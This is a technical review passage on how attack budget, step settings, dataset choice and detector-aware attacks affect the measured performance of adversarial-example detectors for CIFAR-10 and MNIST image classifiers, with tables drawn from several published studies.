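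At an epsilon of 0, each attacked image is identical to its clean original, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the TPR equals the FPR. System robust accuracy starts at 100% if the tester counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. As epsilon grows from 0, the AUROC under a fixed attack therefore usually rises, while robust accuracy under a detector-aware attack can only fall.

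### Fixed attacks from 0.01 to 0.10

Yun and colleagues tested their detectors on CIFAR-10 against four fixed attacks (FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square), with epsilon from 0.01 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01. As epsilon increased, AUROC generally rose for RT, which detects inconsistency between layers, and often fell for LT, which detects unstable outputs. The AUROC of RLT, which combines the two, also generally rose and changed more smoothly than that of RT or LT. The details varied by attack.

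To save time, the sweep used detectors trained for fewer rounds than those in the paper's main comparison, so it shows the direction of each curve more reliably than its height. Seven of the ten budgets are larger than the customary 8/255, and none is smaller than 0.01.

RLT's results under FGSM give an idea of the size of the effect. Its AUROC was 99.85% at an epsilon of 0.05, but only about 96.0% to 98.6% at 8/255.

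RT probably improves because a larger change to the image shifts the internal features further, which makes them harder to reconstruct. LT probably declines because its score depends on how unsure the classifier is. An attack with a small budget may leave the image close to a class boundary, but with a larger budget, PGD can keep raising the loss until the classifier is confident of the wrong label.

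LT measures this uncertainty by entropy. If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the entropy is about 0.67. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.056, which lowers the LT score by 2.5 if nothing else changes. At 0.9999 and 0.0001, the score is 6.5 lower than at 0.60 and 0.40. A developer who relied on LT alone could therefore find a cruder, more visible attack harder to detect.

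RLT partly avoids this problem, because it also treats an unusually low LT score as suspicious.

At the top of the sweep, where epsilon is 0.10 (about 25/255), RLT may also be reacting to the size of the change. Harmless random noise of up to 32/255 raised its FPR from 5% to 17.5%. Part of a high AUROC at large budgets may therefore come from sensitivity to the size of the change, which would also cause false alarms on noisy photographs.

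### When the attack fails to change the label

At a small epsilon, the classifier still labels many attacked images correctly. Yun and colleagues measured this with a version of PGD that limits the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They raised epsilon until their classifier mislabelled every attacked image, which happened at 0.6.

The second column below gives their results. The third contains invented values, based on the assumption that the detector has an AUROC of 0.98 on attacked images with a wrong label and 0.60 on the rest at every budget.

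| L2 budget | Attacked images still labelled correctly | AUROC over all attacked images (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.97% | 0.828 |
| 0.2 | 6.21% | 0.956 |
| 0.3 | 0.74% | 0.977 |
| 0.6 | 0.00% | 0.980 |

Raising the attack budget from 0.1 to 0.6 increases this detector's AUROC by 15 points, but only because failed attacks make up less of the positive set. The detector is no better at finding harmful images at the larger budget.

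Dropping the failed attacks removes this effect, but the AUROCs at budgets of 0.1 and 0.6 then describe different groups of images. At 0.1, the positive set contains about 60% of the images. Some were already mislabelled, and the others were close enough to a class boundary for a small change to push them across. At 0.6, the positive set contains every image. A detector that looks for low-confidence predictions may do unusually well on the images near the boundary.

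A tester can avoid this by using the same images at every budget, such as those whose label the attack changed at the smallest budget. Showing the attack's success rate next to the AUROC also helps. *SpectralDefense* (2021) plots both against epsilon for a detector based on image frequencies, tested with FGSM, BIM and PGD on CIFAR-10.

Yin and colleagues found that some altered images within their budgets didn't fool the classifier, so they include these failed attacks in the total but don't count them as misses. Because their CIFAR-10 classifier labels 95% of clean images correctly, a detector that accepted every image would have a miss rate of only about 5% at a tiny epsilon.

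Some scores, such as rectified rejection, are designed to separate correct predictions from wrong ones rather than attacked images from clean ones. Rectified rejection does this by lowering the classifier's confidence when its prediction is probably wrong. For such a score, a failed attack counts as a negative because the classifier still labels the image correctly. Raising epsilon from 8/255 to 16/255 makes some of these attacks succeed and turns those negatives into positives, so the AUROC changes partly because the two groups contain different images. This matters especially with adversarially trained classifiers, which often still label half of the attacked images correctly at 8/255.

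### Small attacks that get through

Under a fixed attack, the most harmful budget may be one in the middle. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* reports detection results for AutoAttack at budgets as low as 0.5/255. These are the figures for one version of its detector:

| Epsilon | Attacks that changed the label | Share missed by the detector | Changed the label and got through |
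|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.41% | 14.00% | 13.22% |
| 1/255 | 56.39% | 30.33% | 17.10% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.14% | 40.67% | 9.41% |

The last column is the product of the other two. As the change gets smaller, the detector misses more attacks, but fewer do any harm. Of these three budgets, 1/255 is the most damaging. The share that gets through also peaks at 1/255 for two other versions of the detector, but for a fourth it falls steadily from 29.9% to 11.0%.

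Attacks with a large budget, such as 8/255, are the easiest to detect. In a test at that budget with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, AutoAttack changed the classifier's prediction on every image, and each of the four versions of the detector missed at most 7% of the attacked images.

An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can also change it by less, so a test that always uses the full budget can overstate how much protection a detector gives. This is true even if the attacker has no access to the detector, because they only have to suspect that one exists and use a smaller perturbation.

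Rounding in 8-bit image files limits how small the attack budget can be. Saving an image preserves a change of 1/255 but rounds away any change smaller than 0.5/255, so the 0.5/255 attack is right at the limit.

### RLT and BEYOND change places

The effect of epsilon is much larger when the attacker targets the detector. Yun and colleagues tested six detectors on CIFAR-10 with Orthogonal-PGD, a detector-aware form of PGD, at budgets of 0.01 and 8/255. The table gives system robust accuracy among images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack:

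| Detector | 0.01, 5% FPR | 8/255, 5% FPR | 0.01, 50% FPR | 8/255, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 13.80% | 98.81% | 48.20% |
| RLT | 75.40% | 33.70% | 99.58% | 80.77% |
| DLA | 62.60% | 0.00% | 83.70% | 28.20% |
| SID | 6.90% | 0.00% | 23.40% | 1.60% |
| SPAM | 1.20% | 0.00% | 46.00% | 38.00% |
| Trapdoor | 0.00% | 0.00% | 7.00% | 8.00% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, raising the attack budget from 0.01 to 8/255 increases the attacker's success rate from 11.6% to 86.2% against BEYOND and from 24.6% to 66.3% against RLT. BEYOND is 13 points better than RLT at the smaller budget but 20 points worse at the larger one, so someone who tested at only one budget would choose a different detector depending on which budget they used.

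The two lines cross at a budget between 0.01 and 0.031. If both fell linearly, they would cross at about 0.018 (4.7/255), but the real curves may bend, so only tests at budgets in between could locate the crossing.

DLA's result also depends heavily on the budget. At 0.01 it protects 62.6% of images, not far behind RLT, but at 8/255 it protects none. At an FPR of 50%, DLA leads SPAM by almost 38 points at 0.01 but trails it by about 10 at 8/255.

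RLT and BEYOND both had AUROCs above 99% under fixed PGD, but these scores did not reveal RLT's weakness against Orthogonal-PGD. With epsilon at 8/255 and FPR at 5% for both attacks, RLT protected 99.27% of images from fixed PGD but only 33.70% from Orthogonal-PGD.

True protection can't rise with epsilon, but in the last row of the table, at an FPR of 50%, Trapdoor's robust accuracy goes up from 7% to 8% when epsilon triples from 0.01 to 8/255. The difference is small and may come from a different selection of images. The attack at 8/255 may also have failed to find some evasions that exist at 0.01. In either case, every figure in the table is an upper limit, because a better attack could only lower it.

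### Detectors trained at 2/255 and 8/255

Yin and colleagues train the detectors in their method, GAT, on attacks limited to a chosen epsilon, so epsilon affects training as well as testing. Each detector's AUROC measures how well it separates clean images of the class it accepts from images of other classes that PGD has altered to get past it. The AUROC falls as epsilon grows, as expected when the attack targets the detector directly.

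The table compares one set of detectors trained and tested at 2/255 with another set trained and tested at 8/255:

| Class | AUROC at 2/255 | AUROC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| Automobile | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| Airplane | 0.987 | 0.923 |
| Bird | 0.972 | 0.839 |
| Cat | 0.950 | 0.789 |
| Average of all ten | 0.980 | 0.894 |

On average, the detectors rank about 2% of pairs wrongly at 2/255 and 11% at 8/255. The drop in AUROC varies widely by class, with the ship detector falling by less than 4 points and the cat detector by 16. Birds, cats, deer and dogs have the four lowest AUROCs at both budgets, perhaps because these animals look alike, so a small change can make one look like another. All the CIFAR-10 figures may be slightly too high, because the team used test-set performance to choose which saved version of each detector to report.

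In these tests every detector faced the epsilon it was trained for. A few other tests changed the epsilon after training:

| Detector | Trained at | AUROC at the smaller budget | AUROC at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, airplane | 2/255 | 0.9866 (2/255) | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, airplane | 8/255 | 0.9841 (2/255) | 0.9234 (8/255) |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 0.3 | 0.99959 (0.3) | 0.99436 (0.5) |
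| MNIST, digit 0 | 0.5 | 0.99966 (0.3) | 0.99830 (0.5) |

A detector trained at a large epsilon did almost as well against attacks at a smaller epsilon as a detector trained at the smaller one. A detector trained at a small epsilon did noticeably worse against attacks at a larger one. When the MNIST detector trained at 0.3 faced attacks at 0.5, its ranking errors rose from 4 to 56 in 10,000 pairs, compared with 17 for the detector trained at 0.5.

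Detection is still possible at a budget of 0.5, even though an attacker can then turn any digit into a uniform grey square. A detector has an easier task than a classifier because it only has to recognise that the square doesn't look like a clean zero.

Training at the largest epsilon takes longer and can lower the AUROC on unaltered images. At 2/255, the airplane detector became robust within a few thousand training steps, and its AUROC on unaltered images rose slightly, from 0.9971 to 0.9981. At 8/255, training had not settled after 20,000 steps, and the AUROC on unaltered images fell to 0.9909.

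Tests above the training budget matter because a defence can collapse there. Yin and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, which have no detector:

| Classifier | Trained at | Mislabelled at that budget | Mislabelled at a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.0% | 94.1% (at 0.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.1% | 70.9% (at 12/255) |

The MNIST classifier looks excellent at an attack budget of 0.3 and is close to useless at 0.4. The CIFAR-10 classifier is much weaker at its training budget, but its performance declines more gradually at larger budgets. A single test at the training budget would not show either pattern. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) describes the broader problem that robust models usually perform poorly against types of attack that were absent from their training.

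### Steps and step size

The number of steps and their size determine whether the attack can use the epsilon it has. Yun and colleagues use 50 steps of 0.002 in their standard PGD tests. A pixel value that starts at one end of its allowed range needs this many to reach the other:

| Epsilon | Steps needed to cross the whole range | Share of the 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 40% |
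| 8/255 | 32 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 200% |

At an epsilon of 0.01, the attack has 40 steps left to adjust the perturbation after moving a pixel across its full allowed range. At 0.10, a pixel that starts at one end of the range gets no further than the middle. If the sweep from 0.01 to 0.10 used these settings, its PGD attacks had less opportunity to search the allowed range as epsilon grew. A curve over epsilon would then combine the effects of a larger perturbation and a less thorough search.

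The solution is to increase the number of steps in proportion to epsilon. When Yin and colleagues raised epsilon from 8/255 to 12/255 in their classification tests, they kept the step size at 2/255 and raised the number of steps from 20 to 30. Both attacks could therefore cross the full range from −epsilon to +epsilon two and a half times.

They also checked whether more computation would weaken their detectors. These are the AUROCs of two detectors trained at 8/255 with 40 steps of 0.5/255. Epsilon is 8/255 in every row:

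| Steps | Step size (out of 255) | Airplane | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.9224 | 0.9533 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.9234 | 0.9553 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.9231 | 0.9550 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.9205 | 0.9504 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.9203 | 0.9500 |

Increasing the attack from 40 steps to 500 lowers the airplane detector's performance by 0.3 points and the automobile detector's by 0.5. Most of the drop occurs by 200 steps. This suggests that more steps of the same attack would change little, but a different attack could still do better.

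Another pair of detectors shows that relying on a single step size can be misleading. Both were trained against 10-step attacks with an epsilon of 2/255, but the step size was 0.5/255 for one and 1/255 for the other.

| Test attack | Trained with steps of 0.5/255 | Trained with steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.5/255 | 0.9866 | 0.9965 |
| 40 steps of 0.1/255 | 0.9892 | 0.8848 |

The detector trained with larger steps looks better under the first attack, but under the second it ranks 11.5% of pairs wrongly, more than 30 times as many as under the first. Epsilon is the same in all four tests.

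Yin and colleagues traced the failure to the training images. An attack with large steps produced images that were essentially noise, and the detector learned to separate them perfectly within a hundred training steps by recognising traces that an attack with smaller steps didn't leave. Meanwhile, its AUROC on unaltered test images fell to about 0.95 and didn't recover.

### Restarts

Restarts give the attack more chances at each image within the same epsilon. If each run independently had a 5% chance of getting an image past the detector, the chance of at least one success would be

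1 − (1 − 0.05)ʳ

after r runs. That is 40% after 10 runs and 92% after 50.

Real runs are rarely independent, and restarts add little if the loss leads every run to much the same result. For example, Yin and colleagues' airplane detector had an AUROC of 0.9234 at 8/255 with a fixed start and 0.9233 with ten random starts. At 2/255 the two figures were identical to four decimal places. On MNIST at 0.5, fifty restarts lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.9983 to 0.9978.

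Other defences may depend more on where the attack starts, and a tester can't know this in advance. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, which trains a classifier so that the system can reject images it classifies with low confidence, used a much more demanding test. It ran seven attacks for each type of limit on the change, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps per run, and counted the worst result for each test image over all attacks and restarts. One attack could therefore take up to 250,000 steps on a single image, 5,000 times as many as one run of 50 steps.

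Taking the worst result for each image across all attacks is stricter than taking the worst average for any single attack. Suppose attack A gets half of the images past the detector and attack B gets the other half past. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

The effect of restarts on RLT under a detector-aware attack is still unknown. Yun and colleagues leave restart strategies and stronger detector-aware attacks to future work, so RLT's 33.7% at 8/255 could fall further.

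### Reading a curve over epsilon

Plotting protection against epsilon shows where it starts to fail and how fast it declines. The tester needs several budgets below the intended one and at least one above it, with enough attack steps at each. Under a fixed attack, the lowest point may be at a small epsilon, as it was for the detectors that let through most attacks at 1/255. Under a detector-aware attack, the lowest point should be at the largest epsilon, and if the curve turns upwards, the attack probably needs more work.

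The curve also shows how large a change an attacker needs to get past the detector. Yin and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of clean images, then searched for the smallest L2 change that got each attacked image accepted with a wrong label. They compared the average with the one for the strongest detector in Carlini and Wagner's earlier comparison. The last column converts each average into the change per pixel value that would give the same L2 distance if every value changed equally.

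| Dataset | Detector | Average L2 change needed | Equivalent change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | strongest earlier detector | 3.68 | 0.13 |
| MNIST | GAT, trained at 0.3 | 4.40 | 0.16 |
| MNIST | GAT, trained at 0.5 | 5.65 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | strongest earlier detector | 1.1 | 5/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAT, trained at 8/255 | 1.5 | 7/255 |

On CIFAR-10, the average smallest change needed to defeat GAT was about 36% larger than for the earlier detector. Testers don't have to choose an epsilon for this measure, but an average can hide images that need hardly any change, and the smallest change is difficult to find. Yin and colleagues' search failed on about 5% of images for the MNIST detector trained at 0.5. They call the averages imprecise and recommend that future work test detectors at fixed budgets instead.

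## Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 give different answers

Detectors usually have higher AUROCs on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although the usual attack budget on MNIST is almost ten times as large. Much of the difference comes from the images. Classifier accuracy also matters, but it usually changes with the dataset, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Grey pixels on a black background

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) plots how often each pixel value occurs in the two datasets. Most MNIST values are close to 0 or 1, while CIFAR-10 values are spread over the whole range.

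The invented rows of pixels below show what this means for a detector. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a pixel counts as grey if its value is between 13 and 242, which leaves out the darkest 5% and the brightest 5% of the range.

| Six neighbouring pixels | Values | Grey pixels | Average difference between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST background, clean | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST background, attacked at 0.3 | 76, 0, 0, 76, 76, 0 | 3 | 45.6 |
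| CIFAR-10 fur, clean | 120, 134, 109, 127, 141, 115 | 6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10 fur, attacked at 8/255 | 128, 142, 101, 135, 133, 107 | 6 | 23.4 |

PGD can only brighten a black pixel, because clipping returns any negative value to 0. If the perturbation is positive on about half of the background pixels, those pixels turn grey.

Suppose a clean digit has 600 black pixels, 100 fully inked pixels and 84 grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. An attack that turns half of the black background grey adds 300 grey pixels. If no clean digit has more than 200 grey pixels, a detector without a neural network can reach an AUROC of 1 by counting them.

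This detector would flag attacked images even when the classifier still labels them correctly, because PGD's random start adds a number between −0.3 and +0.3 to every pixel value, which lifts 42% of black pixels above 0.05 before the first step. It would also flag unattacked digits from a noisy scanner.

Counting grey pixels is useless on CIFAR-10 because almost every pixel is already grey. Measuring the difference between neighbouring pixels doesn't help much either. The attack raises the average difference in the fur from 19.4 to 23.4, but a clean photograph of gravel could easily have a higher value. A change of 8 levels would stand out in a patch of clear sky, where neighbouring pixels differ by only a level or two, but many photographs contain no such patch.

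### Changing the pixels while keeping the task

Ding and colleagues tested how much pixel values matter by altering the images and keeping the labels the same. They made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST with a formula that pushes pixel values towards 0 and 1. At level 16, a value of 0.4 becomes about 0.09 and 0.6 becomes about 0.91. This puts the two values about four times as far apart, but the attack budget is still 8/255.

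They also used Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey pictures of clothes in the same format as MNIST, and a version that keeps only the outlines. For each set of images they trained a new classifier adversarially and attacked it with PGD:

| Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, values pushed towards 0 and 1 | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, original | 81.2% | 65.3% |
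| Fashion-MNIST, outlines only | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information than the original pictures, and ordinary classifiers are less accurate on them (88.3% against 92.7%), but adversarially trained classifiers resist attacks far better on the outlines. Robustness therefore depends on the pixel values as well as how hard the images are to classify. Conversely, smoothing MNIST, which makes its pixel values less extreme, lowered accuracy under attack.

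The reason is less clear. Ding and colleagues got much the same results when they let the attack push pixels outside the valid range, so the effect doesn't seem to arise mainly because a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. Images of different classes also lie further apart when their pixel values are extreme, but this explained only part of the effect. The experiments tested classifiers without detectors, so they are only indirect evidence about detection.

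Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their detector measures how easily a further attack can change an image's label. Averaged over four attacks, the change needed was about 75 times as large for clean images as for attacked ones on MNIST, but only about 5 times as large on CIFAR-10.

Most of that difference comes from the clean images. Images attacked with the basic iterative method were about equally close to a class boundary in both datasets, but clean MNIST digits were about nine times as far from a boundary as clean CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that relies on this distance therefore has a much wider range of usable thresholds on MNIST.

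### Feature squeezing in 2017

Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's predictions before and after smoothing the image, on both datasets. They used Carlini and Wagner's attacks, not PGD, and the attacker ignored the detector. On each dataset they chose the threshold that classified the most training images correctly as clean or attacked:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
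|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.871 |
| Threshold, on a scale from 0 to 2 | 0.115 | 0.742 |
| Attacked images flagged | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Clean images flagged | 1.7% | 20.3% |
| Classifier's clean accuracy | 99.5% | 78.3% |
| Clean accuracy after smoothing | 99.4% | 73.0% |

The CIFAR-10 threshold is more than six times the MNIST threshold, but the detector still flags about twelve times as many clean images.

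The two TPRs look similar only because they were measured at very different FPRs. At an FPR of 5%, the detector caught at least 99.3% of adversarial examples on MNIST but at most about 73% on CIFAR-10. A higher TPR on CIFAR-10 would have pushed the AUROC above the reported 0.871, because the TPR was at least 95.3% at FPRs of 20.3% and above.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the CIFAR-10 classifier's unstable predictions. The classifier mislabelled 217 of the 1,000 clean images they used to measure its accuracy. Smoothing lowered that accuracy by 5.3 points, so it must have changed the predicted label of at least 5.3% of those images.

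A weak classifier can raise the FPR even if the detector works equally well on both datasets. Suppose it flags 2% of correctly labelled clean images and 60% of mislabelled ones:

| Classifier's clean accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2.3% |
| 95.0% | 4.9% |
| 78.3% | 14.6% |

The whole difference between the first and last rows comes from the classifier, so comparing only those rows doesn't show that photographs are harder to protect than digits. To distinguish the effect of the classifier from that of the image type, a tester can report the FPR separately for correctly labelled and mislabelled clean images, or repeat the test with a better classifier.

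The choice of images probably also helped the MNIST result a little. Xu and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images and used the first 6,000 as clean examples, and the first 5,000 MNIST test digits are easier than the last 5,000.

### A 2025 comparison with two sets of classifiers

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, report AUROCs under fixed PGD on both datasets, with two classifiers for each. Their detector adds random noise to an image, measures how much each neuron's output changes, and passes these changes to a small network trained on clean and attacked images. They compare it with Zhao and colleagues' detector and two others. One counts how often the label changes when the classifier's weights are randomly altered, and the other checks whether confidence grows steadily through the classifier's layers.

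| | MNIST, 98.3% accurate | CIFAR-10, 90.5% accurate | MNIST, 98.4% accurate | CIFAR-10, 96.2% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCCR, trained on PGD | 0.997 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.9996 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.978 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Altered weights | 0.953 | 0.874 | not tested | not tested |
| Growth of confidence | not tested | not tested | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Zhao and colleagues' detector ranks about 10% of pairs wrongly with the less accurate CIFAR-10 classifier and about 0.3% with the more accurate one, at which point the gap between the datasets nearly disappears. This fits Xu and colleagues' explanation.

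Accuracy can't be the only cause, though. The two MNIST classifiers are almost equally accurate, yet the same detector has an AUROC of 0.978 on one and 1.000 on the other. The networks also differ in design, and Pu and colleagues used an attack library's default settings without stating a budget. Their preprint still lists unfinished work, including more detailed results.

On MNIST with the second classifier, all three detectors have an AUROC of at least 0.999, so the test can't show which is best. Pu and colleagues make the same point about their MNIST results. They also tested the same three detectors on ImageNet photographs, where the AUROCs were 0.983, 0.970 and 0.956. But the ImageNet classifier was only 77.4% accurate, so the lower AUROCs may again come partly from the classifier.

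### Detector-aware PGD at a 1% FPR

Joe and colleagues offer a comparison under a stronger attack. They train a network to cluster the clean images of each class and to put attacked images in a separate cluster. The detector's score is an image's distance from the centre of the nearest clean cluster. Their version of PGD is designed to move an image close to the centre of a wrong class, which would both change the predicted label and lower the score.

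The table gives the attack's success rate with thresholds set for an FPR of 1%. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label, while any wrong label counts as success for an untargeted attack. The AUROC is an average over the classes.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Success, targeted | Success, untargeted | AUROC, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0% | 1% | 1.00 |
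| MNIST | 0.4 | 21% | 51% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 19% | 40% | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 32% | 61% | 0.42 |

Joe and colleagues trained the detectors at 0.3 and 0.03, so the first and third rows are the fairest comparison. The untargeted attack almost never succeeds on MNIST but succeeds on two in five CIFAR-10 images.

They formally define the success rate as a share of all test images, but they describe the measured rates as shares of the images that were labelled correctly and accepted before the attack. The classifiers label 97% of clean MNIST images and 84% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Robust accuracy with detection, which also counts images misclassified or rejected before the attack as failures, is therefore roughly 95% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-10 classifier were 97% accurate and the attack succeeded just as often, the CIFAR-10 figure would rise only to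 about 58%, so the weaker classifier explains a small part of the gap.

A looser threshold also helps much more on MNIST. At an epsilon of 0.4, raising the FPR from 1% to 5% lowers the untargeted attack's success rate from 51% to 9%. On CIFAR-10 at 0.06, raising it from 1% to 10% lowers the success rate only from 61% to 56%. Most of the missed digits score just below the threshold, but many of the missed photographs have scores typical of clean images, so catching them requires a better detection score rather than a looser threshold.

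### When MNIST results mislead

One of Joe and colleagues' baselines is an ordinary classifier that rejects images when its confidence is low. On MNIST with an attack budget of 0.4 and an FPR of 5%, the detector-aware attack succeeded against it only 1% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, the attack succeeded every time. Someone who tested only on MNIST might conclude that this simple method nearly solves the problem.

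The MNIST success rate was still 1% even at an epsilon of 1.0. With that budget, an attacker can replace a 3 with a clean picture of an 8, which the classifier would almost always label "8" with high confidence. A strong enough attack would therefore succeed close to 100% of the time, so the measured 1% means that this attack failed to find changes that exist. On CIFAR-10, the same attack succeeded every time at this budget.

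Attacks aren't always easier to detect on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Joe and colleagues also made attacked images using a substitute classifier, without taking the detector into account, and tested their own version of feature squeezing on them. At a 1% FPR, 96% of attacks succeeded on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, and 55% succeeded on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03. The AUROC was 0.73 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the order Xu and colleagues found.

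The attacks probably explain the reversal, since smoothing removes the small changes made by Carlini and Wagner's attacks more easily than changes of up to 0.3. Pu and colleagues found that random noise limited to 0.3 lowered an ordinary MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 85.3%, while noise limited to 8/255 lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 95.0% to 93.5%. A detector that looks for small, fragile changes may therefore do worse on MNIST, even though a detector that counts grey pixels would do very well there.

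### What each dataset can still show

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and found MNIST easier to protect than CIFAR-10 "by a large margin". Defences tested only on MNIST were typically weaker or useless on CIFAR-10, or kept the classifier from being accurate. They concluded that testing on MNIST alone isn't sufficient.

MNIST is still useful for finding mistakes. The images are small and the classifiers run quickly, so a tester can use many steps and restarts, and can check by eye whether an attacked digit is still readable. If a detector misses fixed attacks at 0.3, the reason is worth understanding before moving to larger images. MNIST also suits mathematical proofs of robustness, which are difficult for large networks. Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on digits rounded to pure black and white and proved that no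 allowed change would raise its error above 3.0%. With the original grey levels, the same method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.7%, so even a proof may depend heavily on the pixel values.

CIFAR-10 is the better test of whether a detector can distinguish an attack from natural texture, and of how many false alarms it raises when the classifier is sometimes unsure. Several recent papers use CIFAR-10 as their only image dataset for detecting attacks. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) uses it for all its experiments, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses it for all its attack-detection tests. *NeuroTrace* (2026) pairs it with malware detection instead of MNIST.

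Under fixed attacks, CIFAR-10 is starting to have the same problem as MNIST. Most of *NeuroTrace*'s AUROCs on CIFAR-10 are close to 1 when the detector is trained and tested on the same family of attacks, which leaves little room to show that another detector is better. Carlini and Wagner expected that testers might eventually need harder datasets such as ImageNet. Testers can still distinguish good detectors on CIFAR-10 by comparing them at a lower FPR, on attacks absent from training, or on attacks that target the detector.

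## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A fixed attack isn't designed to evade the detector, so testing with one shows only whether the detector can detect that attack. Lapid and colleagues trained six networks to tell clean CIFAR-10 images from PGD-attacked ones, and all six had an AUROC of 1.00 against PGD. When the attack was also designed to lower the detector's score, the AUROC of four of them fell to 0.00, which means that nearly every attacked image scored lower than nearly every clean one. The detectors, classifiers and budget were the same in both tests.

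### What a fixed attack can show

Published detectors have failed in the same way. Oliver Bryniarski and colleagues re-tested four of them in 2021, and the AUROC of one fell from 0.994 against a simple attack to below 0.5 against an attack that took the detector into account.

A fixed attack fairly tests protection against attackers who don't know the detector exists. They may have prepared their images before the operator installed the detector, or may be using a public attack tool that targets only the classifier. Fixed attacks are also an easy first check. An attacker who knows the detector can use the fixed attack too, so a detector that misses it won't stop that attacker either.

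The result holds only while the detector stays secret, and an attacker may not need to know all of it. Yun and colleagues tested attacks with partial knowledge on RLT, their combination of the RT and LT scores. With a budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 50%, an attack on the full RLT score left 31.5% of images misclassified and undetected, compared with 27.9% for an attack on RT alone and 27.0% for one on LT alone. An attacker with full access to only one of the two scores therefore did almost as well as one with access to both.

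### Two goals and three rates

Yun and colleagues combine the attacker's two goals, a wrong label and a low detector score, in one quantity, which PGD then tries to increase:

L(x + δ, y) − λ × score(x + δ)

Here δ is the change to the image, which must stay within the budget, and L is the classifier's loss for the correct label y. The weight λ sets how much a low detector score counts compared with a high loss. At λ = 0, this is the fixed attack. If λ is very large, the attack lowers the detector score but may leave the classifier's prediction unchanged, so a tester has to try several values of λ.

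Yun and colleagues define three rates, starting from the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack:

- The label-change rate is the share of these images that the classifier mislabels after the attack.
- The evasion rate is the share of the mislabelled images that score at or below the threshold.
- The joint success rate is the share of the starting images that meet both conditions, and it equals the product of the other two rates.

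System robust accuracy is 100% minus the joint success rate. These invented results show why a paper should report all three:

| Attack | Labels changed | Detector evaded, given a changed label | Both at once | System robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the detector | 100% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| balances the two goals | 90% | 60% | 54% | 46% |
| concentrates on the detector | 5% | 100% | 5% | 95% |

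The first attack changes every label and the third evades the detector every time, but only the second often does both. The joint rate can also mislead on its own. A robust accuracy of 95% under the third attack is not due to the detector, which the attack always evades, and it would fall sharply if another attack changed more labels while keeping the detector's scores as low.

AUROC is a poor metric for this kind of test because it depends on where the attack stops. Suppose the threshold has an FPR of 5%, and the attack lowers each image's score until it is just below the threshold. The detector then misses every attack, but each attacked image still outscores about 95% of clean ones, so the AUROC is about 0.95. If the attack keeps lowering the scores, the AUROC can fall to 0, even though the detector misses no more attacks than before. Reversing the score wouldn't help, since the attacker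 would push it the other way.

### RLT against a detector-aware attack

Yun and colleagues ran their main detector-aware test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 50 steps of 0.002 and λ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. RLT converts its component scores to percentiles in small jumps, so the conversion has no useful gradient. The team used a straight-line approximation to compute gradients but kept the exact conversion for the score. Without the approximation, the attack might have stalled and made RLT look robust.

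The table gives the lowest and highest average system robust accuracy over the three values of λ. The second column shows what a detector would achieve by flagging images at random if the attack changed every label.

| FPR | Flagging at random | RLT, fixed PGD | RLT, detector-aware PGD | RLT with an adversarially trained classifier, detector-aware PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 99.27% | 20.72–23.39% | 93.32–93.57% |
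| 10% | 10% | 99.68% | 25.96–32.92% | 93.38–94.46% |
| 25% | 25% | 99.92% | 44.48–54.32% | 93.97–95.40% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.95% | 68.53–74.83% | 96.32–97.30% |

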